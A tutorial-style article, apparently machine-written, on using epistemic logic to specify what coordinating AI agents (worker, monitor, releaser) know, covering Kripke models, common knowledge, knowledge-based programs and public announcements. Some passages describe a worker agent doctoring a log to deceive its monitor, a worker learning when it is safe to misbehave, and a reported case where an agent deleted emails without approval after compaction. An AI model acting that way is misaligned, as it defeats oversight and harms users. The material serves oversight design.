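# Using epistemic logic to specify and check what AI agents know about each other

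## Background: what it means in logic for an agent to know something

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that studies what an agent knows, what it knows about the knowledge of others, and what follows from either. It began in philosophy, and computer scientists and economists now do much of the research. An agent can be a person, a processor in a network or a program that runs on a language model, because the logic requires only an account of what the agent observes.

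When several AI agents share a job, they need a protocol, a fixed set of rules for who does what and when, and those rules may depend on what an agent knows. Suppose a worker agent edits a company's code, a monitor agent can review the log of those edits, and a releaser agent ships the result. Whoever writes the protocol will eventually want a rule such as "ship only if the monitor knows that the worker left the forbidden file alone", and must then define "knows". It isn't enough for the monitor to say that the file was left alone, because a language model can say this without having opened the log. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, make the general point that fluent text alone does not show that an agent's information justifies the action it proposes. Their design includes a program that checks each proposed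 action against a formal record of what the agents know, and blocks the action if its conditions are not met. Such a program needs a definition of knowledge that a machine can evaluate.

The definition in use goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which built on work by Georg Henrik von Wright a decade earlier. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) extended the subject to groups. Lewis noticed that a rule like "stop at red" depends on drivers knowing it, knowing that other drivers know it, and so on without end, a condition now called common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell had given a mathematical treatment in a technical report two years before Lewis. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, brought the idea into economics by proving that if two people start from the same probabilities,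 and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those updated probabilities are equal. Computer scientists took up the subject in 1984, with papers by Daniel Lehmann and by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, the journal version of their paper, observed that network engineers already reasoned this way in conversation, though their written proofs left out the word "knows". An engineer would argue that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived and can delete its copy. The usual textbook is *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi. A shorter introduction is the handbook chapter by van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*.

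### Worlds, and what an agent can tell apart

A world is one complete way the situation could be, as far as the model describes it. Two facts matter for the three agents. Let e stand for "the worker edited the forbidden file" and r for "the monitor reviewed the log". Each can be true or false, so there are four worlds.

Two worlds s and t are indistinguishable to agent i, written s ∼_i t, if they give i exactly the same observations. The worker w sees only whether it edited the file. The monitor m sees whether it reviewed the log and, if it did, whether the file was edited. The releaser d sees neither the edit nor the review. Each agent's observations therefore divide the four worlds into groups, and this division is called the agent's partition.

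| Agent | Observes | Partition of the four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Worker w | e | {(no edit, reviewed), (no edit, unreviewed)} and {(edit, reviewed), (edit, unreviewed)} |
| Monitor m | r, and also e if r is true | {(no edit, reviewed)}, {(edit, reviewed)} and {(no edit, unreviewed), (edit, unreviewed)} |
| Releaser d | nothing | all four worlds in a single group |

The same information can be drawn as a diagram, where a line labeled with an agent's name joins two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The diagram omits the releaser's lines because they would join every pair of worlds.

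```
 (no edit, reviewed)               (edit, reviewed)
          |                                |
          w                                w
          |                                |
(no edit, unreviewed) ----- m ----- (edit, unreviewed)
```

Logicians call a structure like this a Kripke model: a set of worlds, a record of which basic facts hold at which world, and one indistinguishability relation per agent. Knowledge then has a one-line truth condition, in which φ stands for any statement and the sign ⊨ for "makes true":

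s ⊨ K_i φ if and only if t ⊨ φ for every world t with s ∼_i t.

In words, agent i knows φ at a world if φ is true at every world that i cannot distinguish from it.

Suppose the actual world is (no edit, reviewed). The monitor's group contains only that world, and there was no edit there, so K_m ¬e is true (¬ means "not"). The worker's group also contains (no edit, unreviewed), but neither world has an edit, so K_w ¬e is true as well. The worker does not know r, since r is true in one of its two worlds and false in the other. The releaser cannot rule out any of the four worlds, so it does not know whether e is true or whether r is true, the two facts that matter for shipping. It still knows whatever holds in all four worlds, for instance that the worker knows whether it made the edit.

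Because K_i φ is itself a statement with a truth value at each world, it can appear inside another K. For example, K_w K_m ¬e means that the worker knows that the monitor knows there was no edit. It is true if K_m ¬e is true at every world the worker considers possible. K_m ¬e is true at one of these worlds, (no edit, reviewed), but false at another, (no edit, unreviewed), where the monitor has not looked and cannot rule out (edit, unreviewed). K_w K_m ¬e is therefore false at the actual world. K_m K_w ¬e is true there, so although both agents know there was no edit, only the monitor knows that the other knows. The monitor also knows that the worker does not know K_m ¬e.

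The model includes the fact r because r settles what the monitor knows, although nobody ships or withholds code because of r itself. Without r, the model would have only two worlds, edit and no edit. The monitor would either always know which was actual or never know, so the model could not represent the worker's uncertainty about what the monitor knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) makes the same point with a three-world model of two agents who both know p, while one of them does not know that the other knows. That model needs two separate worlds in which p is true, and it matches the left-hand side and bottom right corner of the picture above. No fixed finite number of worlds is enough for every statement about knowledge of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives a similar example with playing cards. Bob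 puts his red card face down and leaves the room for a moment. Afterwards he still knows both cards on the table, but he has to consider two worlds that have the same cards and differ only in whether Ann peeked.

A model also carries assumptions that appear nowhere in its formulas. In all four worlds above, a review never misses an edit, so every agent knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Reasoning About Knowledge* makes the same point with a puzzle in which children see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If one child might not be able to see, the description of each world has to include whether that child can, and this changes the lines between worlds. Anyone who draws such a model for AI agents should probably write down the shared assumptions first, because the diagram does not show them.

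### What a group knows

Conditions in protocols are often about groups, and "the agents know φ" can mean at least three things. The operators for a group G are:

| Operator | Reading | True at world s if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| E_G φ | everyone in G knows φ | K_i φ is true at s for every i in G |
| D_G φ | φ is distributed knowledge in G | φ is true at every world t that no member of G can distinguish from s |
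| C_G φ | φ is common knowledge in G | φ is true at every world reachable from s by one or more steps, where each step joins two worlds that some member of G cannot tell apart |

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group would know if they pooled everything they know. A world remains possible only if no member can exclude it. Let G be the worker and the monitor, and let the actual world be (no edit, unreviewed). The worker knows that there was no edit but not whether a review took place. The monitor knows that it did no review but not whether there was an edit. The actual world is the only one that both agents consider possible, so "no edit and no review" is distributed knowledge between them, although neither knows it alone. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) gives an example with three agents and two coins in a box. One agent knows how the first coin lies, another knows how the second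 lies, and the third knows only whether the two match. Any two of them could work out how both coins lie by pooling what they know, but none of them can do so alone.

In the actual world, (no edit, reviewed), the worker and the monitor both know there was no edit, so E_G ¬e is true. But ¬e is not common knowledge, because a worker step leads from this world to (no edit, unreviewed), and a monitor step leads from there to (edit, unreviewed). *Reasoning About Knowledge* proves that "everyone knows that everyone knows ... φ", with k repetitions, holds exactly when φ is true at every world reachable in k steps. Here the statement holds with one repetition but fails with two, which agrees with the earlier finding that the worker does not know that the monitor knows there was no edit.

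The original definition of C_G φ is an infinite conjunction: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. The reachability condition is equivalent, and a program can check it in a finite model by searching a graph. Economists do the same check with partitions. They merge the agents' groups of worlds wherever they overlap and ask whether φ is true throughout the merged group that contains the actual world. For the worker and the monitor, the merged group contains all four worlds, so they have common knowledge only of what is true in every world of the model. For example, they have common knowledge that the monitor knows whether there was an edit exactly when it has reviewed the log.

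Halpern and Moses order these notions by strength. Common knowledge implies every finite level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Each level implies the one below it, down to E_G φ, which implies that someone in the group knows φ, which in turn implies D_G φ. The levels differ when processors have separate memories joined by a network. But if all the processors read one shared memory and base their knowledge on nothing else, their partitions are identical and the levels are equivalent, so anything one of them knows is common knowledge.

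Current work keeps these definitions but adapts the details. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025) defines "everyone" as every agent that has not crashed at that moment, so the group's membership varies from one situation to the next. This seems sensible for AI agents, which also time out and restart. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives what AI agents know from the system's wiring diagram, which determines what each agent observes, and then defines the group operators from that knowledge in the usual way.

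### The principles of knowledge

The truth condition for K_i brings certain principles with it. Logicians know the set as S5, after the axiom system it belongs to.

- Whatever an agent knows is true: K_i φ → φ.
- If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it: K_i φ → K_i K_i φ.
- If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not: ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ.
- An agent knows what follows from its knowledge: if K_i φ and K_i (φ → ψ), then K_i ψ.

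S5 also has a rule that an agent knows whatever is true at every world of the model. The first principle holds because the actual world is always in the agent's own group, so a statement true throughout the group is true at the actual world. The second and third hold because the agent's group is the same at every world in it, so K_i φ is either true at all of those worlds or false at all of them. Either way, the agent knows which. For example, there is no world at which the releaser knows that the file is clean, so at every world it knows that it does not know this.

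Philosophers dispute the middle two principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Timothy Williamson's argument that an agent with slightly inexact observations can know something without knowing that it knows. Hintikka rejected the third principle. He argued that an agent can consider possible a situation in which it has learned more than it has now, but that in that situation it would not consider its present one possible, so the relation between worlds does not run both ways. *Comparing Knowledge* includes a model with such a one-way relation, in which agents are ignorant without knowing it. These objections have less force where the designer fixes in advance what each agent observes and treats two situations as indistinguishable when the agent's observations are the same in both. That relation always runs both ways, and Hintikka's two situations count as distinguishable.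 Whether the definition fits the actual agent remains an open question.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* treats knowledge in a system of several agents as something the designer ascribes from outside. The agent need not compute this knowledge or be able to answer questions based on it. K_m ¬e means that the monitor's observations rule out an edit, and it can be true even if the monitor gives the wrong answer when asked directly. The fourth principle is harmless on this reading, but as a description of an agent's own reasoning it would require the agent to be a perfect logician, a difficulty the literature calls logical omniscience.

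### Knowledge and belief

The standard distinction between knowledge and belief is that only beliefs can be false. The belief operator B_i has its own relation between worlds, and the worlds an agent considers possible under that relation need not include the actual one. The usual logic of belief, KD45, keeps the two introspection principles but replaces the first principle, truth, with the weaker requirement of consistency, which means that an agent never believes a contradiction.

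Suppose now that the worker can doctor the log, and does so after an edit. The monitor reviews the log, finds nothing, and believes there was no edit, so B_m ¬e is true even though ¬e is false. Once a doctored log is among the possible worlds, a clean log looks the same to the monitor whether or not there was an edit, so the monitor does not know that there was none even when the log is accurate. A designer who wants K_m ¬e in the protocol has to rule out doctoring, for example by using a log that the worker cannot write to. Otherwise the designer has to use belief in the condition instead, and specify what happens when the belief is wrong.

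Specifications that use both operators need some care, because principles that seem harmless individually can together make belief equivalent to knowledge. Suppose that agents know when they do not know something, that their beliefs are consistent, and that they believe whatever they know. If an agent believes that it knows φ but does not, then it knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not, and its beliefs contradict each other. An agent that believes it knows φ must therefore know φ, which is already odd. If we add the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, every belief becomes knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving up any one of the four assumptions avoids this collapse. A milder repair that also works is to apply the principle that agents believe whatever they know only to plain facts, and not to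 statements that themselves mention knowledge or belief.

High confidence also falls short of knowledge. A monitor that gives 99 percent probability to "no edit" still considers an edit possible, so it does not know that there was no edit. Nasiri and colleagues attach a positive weight to every history an agent considers possible and define knowledge as probability one. As long as every weight stays above zero, this is equivalent to defining knowledge as truth in every history the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and changing the weights changes how confident the agent is but not what it knows.

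## Stating what an agent must know before it acts

The model of the worker, the monitor and the releaser has no time in it. In a running system the worker might edit the file after the review, and the releaser might ship the code long after it heard from the monitor. A rule such as "ship only if the monitor knows that the worker left the forbidden file alone" therefore has to be true or false at each step. Temporal epistemic logic handles this by combining K with operators for past and future. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, uses these among others:

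| Operator | True at a step if and only if |
|---|---|
| G φ | φ is true at this step and at every later one |
| F φ | φ is true at this step or at some later one |
| P φ | φ is true at this step or at some earlier one |
| X φ | φ is true at the next step |

From here on, let e be true only at a step at which the worker edits the file. "There has been no edit so far" is then ¬P e, or *clean* for short. The rule becomes

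G(release → K_m clean).

In words, whenever the releaser ships, the monitor knows at that step that there has been no edit so far. The English rule could also have meant that the monitor knew this at some earlier time (G(release → P K_m clean)), or that the monitor also knows the worker will never edit the file in the future (G(release → K_m(clean ∧ G ¬e))). Most of the work of formalizing a requirement is choosing between readings like these.

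### Runs and local states

To evaluate such a formula we need a model that includes time, and the standard one is the interpreted system of Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. A run ρ is one complete history of the system from its start. At each time t the run has a global state, which consists of one local state for each agent and a state of the environment for everything else, such as messages in transit. A point (ρ, t) is a run together with a time. A system R is a set of runs, and it becomes an interpreted system once we specify which basic facts hold at each point. Agent i cannot distinguish two points if it has the same local state at both. The truth condition for knowledge is the same as before, with the points of R in place of worlds.

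The designer decides what goes into a local state. As a rule of thumb, Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, suggests including the local information the agent may use when choosing what to do. In practice it is easier to start from an observation function, which determines what each agent sees of each event. In Bollig's version, each agent has a list of facts it can see, and the function deletes all other facts from each step. If a heartbeat signal and an edit happen at the same step, and the monitor's list contains only the heartbeat, the monitor observes only the heartbeat.

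Changing this function alone can change what an agent knows. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a hiring system in which an applicant picks a job and a gender for each application, a recruiter picks the preferred values, and the applicant gets an offer if the two choices match. The system has two versions with the same runs. In the first, the applicant sees the recruiter's choice after the decision, and in the second the choice stays hidden. If the applicant applied for an IT job when the recruiter wanted someone in sales, the applicant in the first version knows that applying for sales would have led to an offer. In the second version, the applicant knows only that some other application would have.

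What an agent knows depends as much on the set of runs R as on what the agent observes. In one of Moses's examples, four agents stand in a row, each with a number, and the first has to print the largest. Its own number is 75, and it receives the number 100 from its neighbor. The first agent then knows the maximum if the protocol has each agent pass on the larger of its own number and the one it received, but not if the neighbor only reports its own number. If there might be a fifth agent, even a full list of the four numbers isn't enough. A designer who leaves lost messages or failed tool calls out of R will overestimate what the agents know, because the model excludes the failures that would leave them uncertain.

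### Clocks and memory

Whether a knowledge condition holds often depends on whether the agents' local states let them always know the time. In a synchronous system, points that an agent cannot distinguish always have the same time. Bollig makes the system synchronous by giving every agent an observation at every step, even if the observation is empty. In the asynchronous variant, an agent's record omits the steps at which it sees nothing.

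One of Bollig's small systems shows the difference. In a version with our agents, the monitor sees a heartbeat from the worker at every step except during an edit, which takes one whole step. With synchronous observation, the monitor notices the step without a heartbeat and knows that there was an edit. With asynchronous observation, it doesn't register that step, so it sees the same sequence of heartbeats as in a run without an edit and never learns that one happened. A language-model agent that runs only when a message arrives is closer to the asynchronous case, because nothing in its context marks the steps between messages. If every call to the model includes the current time, the agent at least knows the time whenever it acts.

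The other property is memory. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) builds local states from an observation function in three ways: from the current observation alone, from the current observation and the clock, or from the whole sequence of observations so far. The last is called synchronous perfect recall, meaning perfect recall with a clock. *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs* (Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues) also mentions bounded recall, which lies between no memory and perfect memory and is the natural model for an agent with a limited context.

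Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, define perfect recall without assuming a clock. Their definition uses the sequence of local states an agent has been through, with immediate repetitions removed, so that l, l, l′, l, l becomes l, l′, l. The agent has perfect recall if this sequence is the same at any two points it cannot distinguish. An agent with perfect recall that considers a run possible now must therefore have considered it possible all along, since it can't have ruled the run out and then forgotten why. Perfect recall generally requires an unlimited number of local states. It also makes conditions computationally hard to check. Bollig and Függer (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, prove that the synchronous problem can require memory exponential in the size of the input,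 even with one agent and a single K.

### A notice at step 3 and a release at step 14

Suppose the worker can write to the file only at step 1. The monitor reviews the log at step 2 and never misses an edit. At step 3 the releaser receives a notice that reads either "clean" or "edited". From step 4 to step 14 it receives test output that doesn't depend on the notice, and at step 14 it releases the file. The requirement is G(release → K_d clean), and the question is whether K_d clean is true at step 14 of a run without an edit.

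With perfect recall, the releaser can rule out every run with an edit. Its local state is the full list of fourteen observations, the third of which is the clean notice, and in every run with an edit the third observation is different.

Now let the releaser's context hold only the last ten steps. At step 14 it contains observations 5 to 14, which are test output and nothing else. A run with an edit would have produced the same ten observations, so K_d clean is false, although the file is clean and the releaser was told so. The notice is still in the context at step 12, which covers steps 3 to 12, and has gone by step 13. Some other choices of local state give these verdicts:

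| Releaser's local state at step 14 | K_d clean |
|---|---|
| Current observation | False |
| Current observation and the clock | False |
| Last ten observations | False |
| Last ten observations and a flag set by a clean notice | True |
| All fourteen observations | True |

The flag works because the requirement concerns a single fact. Moses similarly notes that perfect recall can take a lot of storage, but an agent needs only one extra bit in its local state to remember that it has performed a particular action. When a protocol depends on many facts, the agent can instead keep a list of the states the system might now be in and update it after each observation. According to *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018), this list often contains all that perfect recall requires, and its size is bounded if the system has finitely many states.

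The result also depends on details of the protocol unrelated to memory. If an "edited" notice stopped the pipeline, runs with an edit would produce no test output after step 3. The output at steps 5 to 14 would then be enough for the releaser to know that the file was clean, even without the flag. If instead the worker could write to the file after the review, the releaser would not know at step 14 that the file was clean. It would still know that the file had been clean at the review, because Bollig shows that under perfect recall, an agent that knows φ will always know afterwards that φ was true at some point (K_i φ → G K_i P φ).

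Language-model agents lose information in this way. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, the agent program usually replaces it with a shorter version, which is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents such as Codex and Claude Code often keep the full history in storage but send only the compacted version to the model from then on. By Moses's rule of thumb, the agent's local state is the compacted version, unless the agent consults the stored history before it acts. Anyone who uses the stored log to work out what the agent knows will get the answer for an agent with perfect recall, which this agent doesn't have.

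Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she reports that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost the instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment with 100 sessions on this incident. The agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction, but it deleted without approval in 30 sessions afterwards, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. They also tested a compactor that keeps only the five latest turns, the same kind of memory as the ten-step context above. It kept almost none of the instructions placed at the start of long contexts. In their remedy, which resembles the flag, a separate program extracts the instructions and attaches them to the summary, and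 more than 90 percent survive.

However, when Wang and colleagues restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of the 100 sessions. The instruction was in the agent's local state, but the agent acted against it. Moses likewise separates getting information to the agent from making sure the agent detects that it has it. K_d clean covers only the first.

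### The knowledge of preconditions principle

So far the knowledge condition on the releaser has been a choice by the designer. Moses proves that it follows from a much more ordinary requirement. He calls the result the knowledge of preconditions principle:

If φ is true whenever agent i performs action α, then K_i φ is true whenever agent i performs α.

Suppose the releaser ships at some point, and take any point it cannot distinguish from that one. Its local state is the same at both points, so if the local state determines whether it ships, it ships at both. Since φ is true whenever the releaser ships, φ is true at the second point. So φ is true at every point the releaser cannot distinguish from the first, which by definition means that the releaser knows φ at the first point.

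Applied to our case, the principle means that any system satisfying G(release → clean) also satisfies

G(release → K_d clean).

The rule "never ship if there has been an edit" doesn't mention knowledge, but it still requires the releaser to know that there has been no edit. Moses compares this with a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine can't reach the rest of the bank, it has to turn Alice away even though she has plenty of money. The same applies to a releaser that has lost contact with the monitor, like the one in the four-world model, which saw neither the edit nor the review. If an edit is possible, such a releaser must never ship, however well it reasons. The releaser with a ten-step context is in the same position at step 14, because if it ships in the clean run it also ships in a run with an edit.

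The principle also applies when φ is itself about knowledge. If the rule is that the monitor must know, then K_m clean has to be true whenever the releaser ships, and so K_d K_m clean has to be true as well. The releaser therefore needs evidence, such as a notice, that the monitor has finished a successful review. Agents that have to act at the same moment need common knowledge, by a longer argument of the same kind.

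The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that in every run of R, including untested runs, φ is true whenever the agent acts. The second is that the agent's local state determines whether it acts. Moses calls such an action a conscious action, though the term has nothing to do with consciousness in the usual sense. An agent with a deterministic protocol satisfies the second assumption if it moves at every step. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) also requires the process to be active at that time, which matters for agents that crash or time out.

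A language model that samples its output at random does not satisfy the second assumption, since it may ship in one run and hold back in another with the same context. The argument can probably be saved for facts about the past and present. Suppose the sampling depends only on the context, and R contains a run for every possible outcome. If the model might ship in a given context, and φ is false at some point with that context, then in some run the model ships at such a point while φ is false. That run violates the requirement however improbable it is, because a requirement that begins with G allows no exceptions.

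The principle gives a necessary condition for acting but doesn't require the agent to act. A releaser that never releases anything satisfies G(release → K_d clean). If the code should eventually be released, the specification needs a second formula, such as G(K_d clean → F release).

### Programs that test for knowledge

The two formulas suggest a program for the releaser: if K_d clean, then release, and otherwise wait. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi call this a knowledge-based program. It looks like ordinary code, except that its tests are statements about what the agent knows. It doesn't specify how the agent gets that knowledge.

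Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, use the example of a sender S and a receiver R connected by a channel that can lose messages. S keeps sending a bit until it knows that R knows the bit. Once R knows the bit, R keeps sending acknowledgements until it knows that S knows that R knows the bit. These two rules describe the whole protocol, and they stay the same whether S learns of the delivery from an acknowledgement or in some other way.

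The difficulty is that the definition is circular. What an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, and which runs are possible depends on what the agents do, which in turn depends on what they know. Sometimes no set of runs fits. Suppose the worker and the monitor see nothing of each other's actions and follow these rules:

- Worker, at step 1: edit the file if you know that the monitor will not review.
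- Monitor, at step 2: review if you do not know that the file is clean.

All runs start the same way, so the worker's test has the same result in all of them. If the worker edits, the file is not clean, so the monitor does not know that it is clean and reviews it. The worker therefore did not know that there would be no review, and should not have edited. If the worker doesn't edit, the file is clean in every run, so the monitor knows that it is clean and does not review it. The worker knows this, so it should have edited. Neither behavior agrees with the program, so no protocol implements it. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes other programs with this problem.

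Other programs have more than one implementation. In an example from Knapp and colleagues, an agent that sees nothing controls a variable x, which starts at 0. It may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and it may set x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. Suppose x can take only the values 0 and 3. Then the agent always knows that x is not 1, so it can set x to 3, and it never knows that x is not 3, so it cannot set x to 1. The program therefore produces only the values 0 and 3, as supposed. By the same reasoning, x could instead take only the values 0 and 1. Two engineers could therefore implement this program correctly and build systems that behave differently.

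Neither problem arises if the agents always know the time and the tests contain no temporal operators. Huang and van der Meyden note that a program then has exactly one implementation, as far as behavior goes, because the tests can be settled one step at a time from what has already happened. With a clock, the agent in the last example knows at time 0 that x is 0, so both tests succeed and it may choose either value. The worker's rule above breaks the second condition because it refers to what the monitor will do later. The releaser's test meets that condition if the system's state records whether there has been an edit, because clean is then a fact about the current state.

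For programs that don't meet this condition, Knapp and colleagues compute which steps must be possible and which cannot be. If some steps fall into neither group, the program does not fully determine its behavior, and whoever wrote it should probably rewrite it.

To run a knowledge-based program, someone has to replace its knowledge tests with ordinary ones. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes a partly automated way to do this. The user replaces each knowledge test with a local variable, chooses how to set it, and has a model checker compare the variable with the original test. For the releaser, the variable could be the flag set by a clean notice. If the flag can be set when K_d clean is false, the releaser may ship an edited file. If K_d clean can be true when the flag is not set, the releaser is safe but waits longer than it has to. For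 example, it might have been able to work out the answer from the test output. Huang and van der Meyden's tool finds the ordinary tests automatically for programs that meet the condition and always terminate.

*A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* explains that it is generally impossible to tell from a single run whether that run is consistent with a knowledge-based program, which is a problem for anyone who audits agents from their logs. A log can show that the releaser shipped after a notice that the file was clean. But whether the releaser knew the file was clean also depends on runs that did not happen, for instance on whether the worker could have forged the notice.

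### Patterns for knowledge conditions

Most conditions on a single action use one of four patterns. W_i φ is Bollig's abbreviation for K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ, and *audit* stands for "an audit is scheduled".

| Pattern | Formula | Plain reading | Where an agent protocol might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that | K_d clean | The releaser knows that there has been no edit | Before shipping |
| Knowing whether | W_m clean | The monitor knows whether there has been an edit | Before closing a review, whatever its result |
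| Not knowing | ¬K_w audit | The worker does not know that an audit is scheduled | While preparing a spot check |
| Knowing that another knows whether | K_d W_m clean | The releaser knows that the monitor has the answer | Before asking the monitor instead of ordering a second review |

The secrecy pattern still allows the worker to know that no audit is scheduled when none is. The worker could then tell when it is safe to misbehave, which may be just what the designer wanted to prevent. The formula ¬W_w audit hides the answer whether or not an audit is scheduled. Diagnosability and opacity, which concern whether an observer ever learns of a hidden event, combine these patterns with G, F and P.

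In the last and least familiar pattern, an agent knows that another agent has the answer without having it itself. Bollig's lecture notes give a small example with two agents, a and b, and a hidden fact h that is either true or false. At step 2, the system sends a signal r that only a can see. At step 3, it sends a signal s that only b can see, but only if h is true.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
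|---|---|---|---|
| What a sees if h is true | nothing | r | nothing |
| What a sees if h is false | nothing | r | nothing |
| What b sees if h is true | nothing | nothing | s |
| What b sees if h is false | nothing | nothing | nothing |

At step 3, agent b knows whether h is true (W_b h), since it sees s in one run and nothing in the other. Agent a has seen the same things in both runs, so W_a h is false. But W_b h is true in both of the runs that a considers possible, so K_a W_b h is true. If a is the releaser, b is the monitor and h means that there was an edit, the releaser now knows that it can ask the monitor whether there was an edit, but it does not yet know enough to ship.

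The example depends on the clock. If h is false, b learns this from the absence of a signal at step 3. With asynchronous observation, b would not know that step 3 had come, so it could not tell "no signal" from "no signal yet". W_b h would then be false in the run without the signal, and K_a W_b h would be false in both runs.

### Common errors

Designers often put the negation in the wrong place. "Ship unless the monitor knows of an edit" is G(release → ¬K_m P e), which holds even if the monitor has never opened the log. The designer almost certainly wanted G(release → K_m ¬P e), which requires the monitor to know that no edit has occurred. In ordinary speech, "the monitor found no edits" can mean either.

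Another mistake is to require truth where the protocol needs knowledge. G(release → clean) works as a requirement on the whole system, because the knowledge of preconditions principle then implies that the releaser knows the file is clean when it releases it. Checking the formula only on a sample of test runs causes problems, because a releaser that ships without knowing whether the file is clean still passes every test in which the worker happened to do its job correctly. The formula also causes problems as an instruction to the agent. The releaser cannot follow "ship if the file is clean", because the state of the file is not part of its local state, and a language model given this instruction will presumably act on its best guess.

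The order of K and the temporal operators matters too. K_d F clean-notice means that the releaser knows now that a clean notice will arrive at some point. F K_d clean-notice means that at some point it will know that one has arrived. A releaser waiting to hear from the monitor usually has no guarantee of the first, but the second may still come true. Rajaona and colleagues built their logic partly to express this difference for programs, between what an agent knows about a program's result before it runs and what the agent knows once it has finished.

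Finally, some specifications treat knowledge and belief as the same thing. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) uses temporal epistemic logic to specify how quickly a network of agents should recover accurate information after a disturbance, and states in a footnote that it uses the two words interchangeably. But the agents can hold inaccurate beliefs after a sensor fault or false messages, and the purpose of the design is to recover from these. Knowledge cannot be false, so K cannot describe the state from which the agents are supposed to recover. Describing that state requires B, and recovery then means that the agents' beliefs are true again.

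## Working out what a message teaches each agent

An interpreted system contains every run from the start, so the designer has to decide what every message looks like before working out what any agent knows. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) instead takes a model of the present situation and a description of one event, such as a message, and computes a model of the situation afterwards. This makes it well suited to working out who will know what if the monitor sends a particular message to particular recipients.

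The four-world model of the worker, the monitor and the releaser is small enough to work through by hand. In it, e means that the worker has edited the forbidden file, and r means that the monitor has reviewed the log. The actual world is (no edit, reviewed).

### Public announcements

A public announcement is a message that every agent receives, where it is also common knowledge that every agent receives it. The first dynamic epistemic logic, which Jan Plaza published in 1989 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers only these. Its rule is to delete every world where the announced formula is false and to leave everything else as it was. The formula [!φ]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ:

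s ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if φ is false at s, or ψ is true at s in the model that keeps only the worlds where φ is true.

Suppose the monitor announces, "I know there was no edit." The formula K_m ¬e is false at (edit, reviewed), where there was an edit, and at both unreviewed worlds, where the monitor cannot rule out an edit. The announcement deletes these three worlds and leaves only (no edit, reviewed). In a model with a single world, whatever is true is common knowledge. So all three agents now have common knowledge that there was no edit, that the monitor reviewed the log, and that the monitor knows the result.

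What the agents learn depends on the exact formula announced. If a trusted outside source had announced only ¬e, both worlds without an edit would remain. The agents would have common knowledge that there was no edit, but neither the worker nor the releaser would know whether the monitor had done its review. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which Ann and Bob each hold a card that is red or white and see only their own. If Ann says "we do not both have white cards", that fact alone leaves three of the four possible deals. But Ann can only know this if her own card is red, which leaves two deals, and since Bob sees his own card, he then knows both cards. A message with content φ from agent i is therefore better modeled as an announcement of K_i φ than of φ alone.

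This analysis assumes that the announcement is true and that everyone trusts it. But a monitor that runs on a language model may write "I know there was no edit" without having opened the log. The event to model is then "the monitor sent these words", and its precondition is whatever leads the monitor to send them. If the monitor sends them in every world, the message eliminates no worlds, and nobody learns anything about the file from it.

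### The muddy children

The muddy children puzzle is the standard exercise in public announcements. Van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, traces it back to a parlor game, described in an 1823 edition of Rabelais, in which players smear each other's faces with burnt cork.

Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and Cath does not. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own, and it is common knowledge that all three reason perfectly. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward.

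Write 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, in the order Alice, Bob, Cath, so that the actual world is 110.

| Event | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | none | 8 |
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | 000 | 7 |
| First request: nobody steps forward | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| Second request: Alice and Bob step forward | 101, 011, 111 | 1 |

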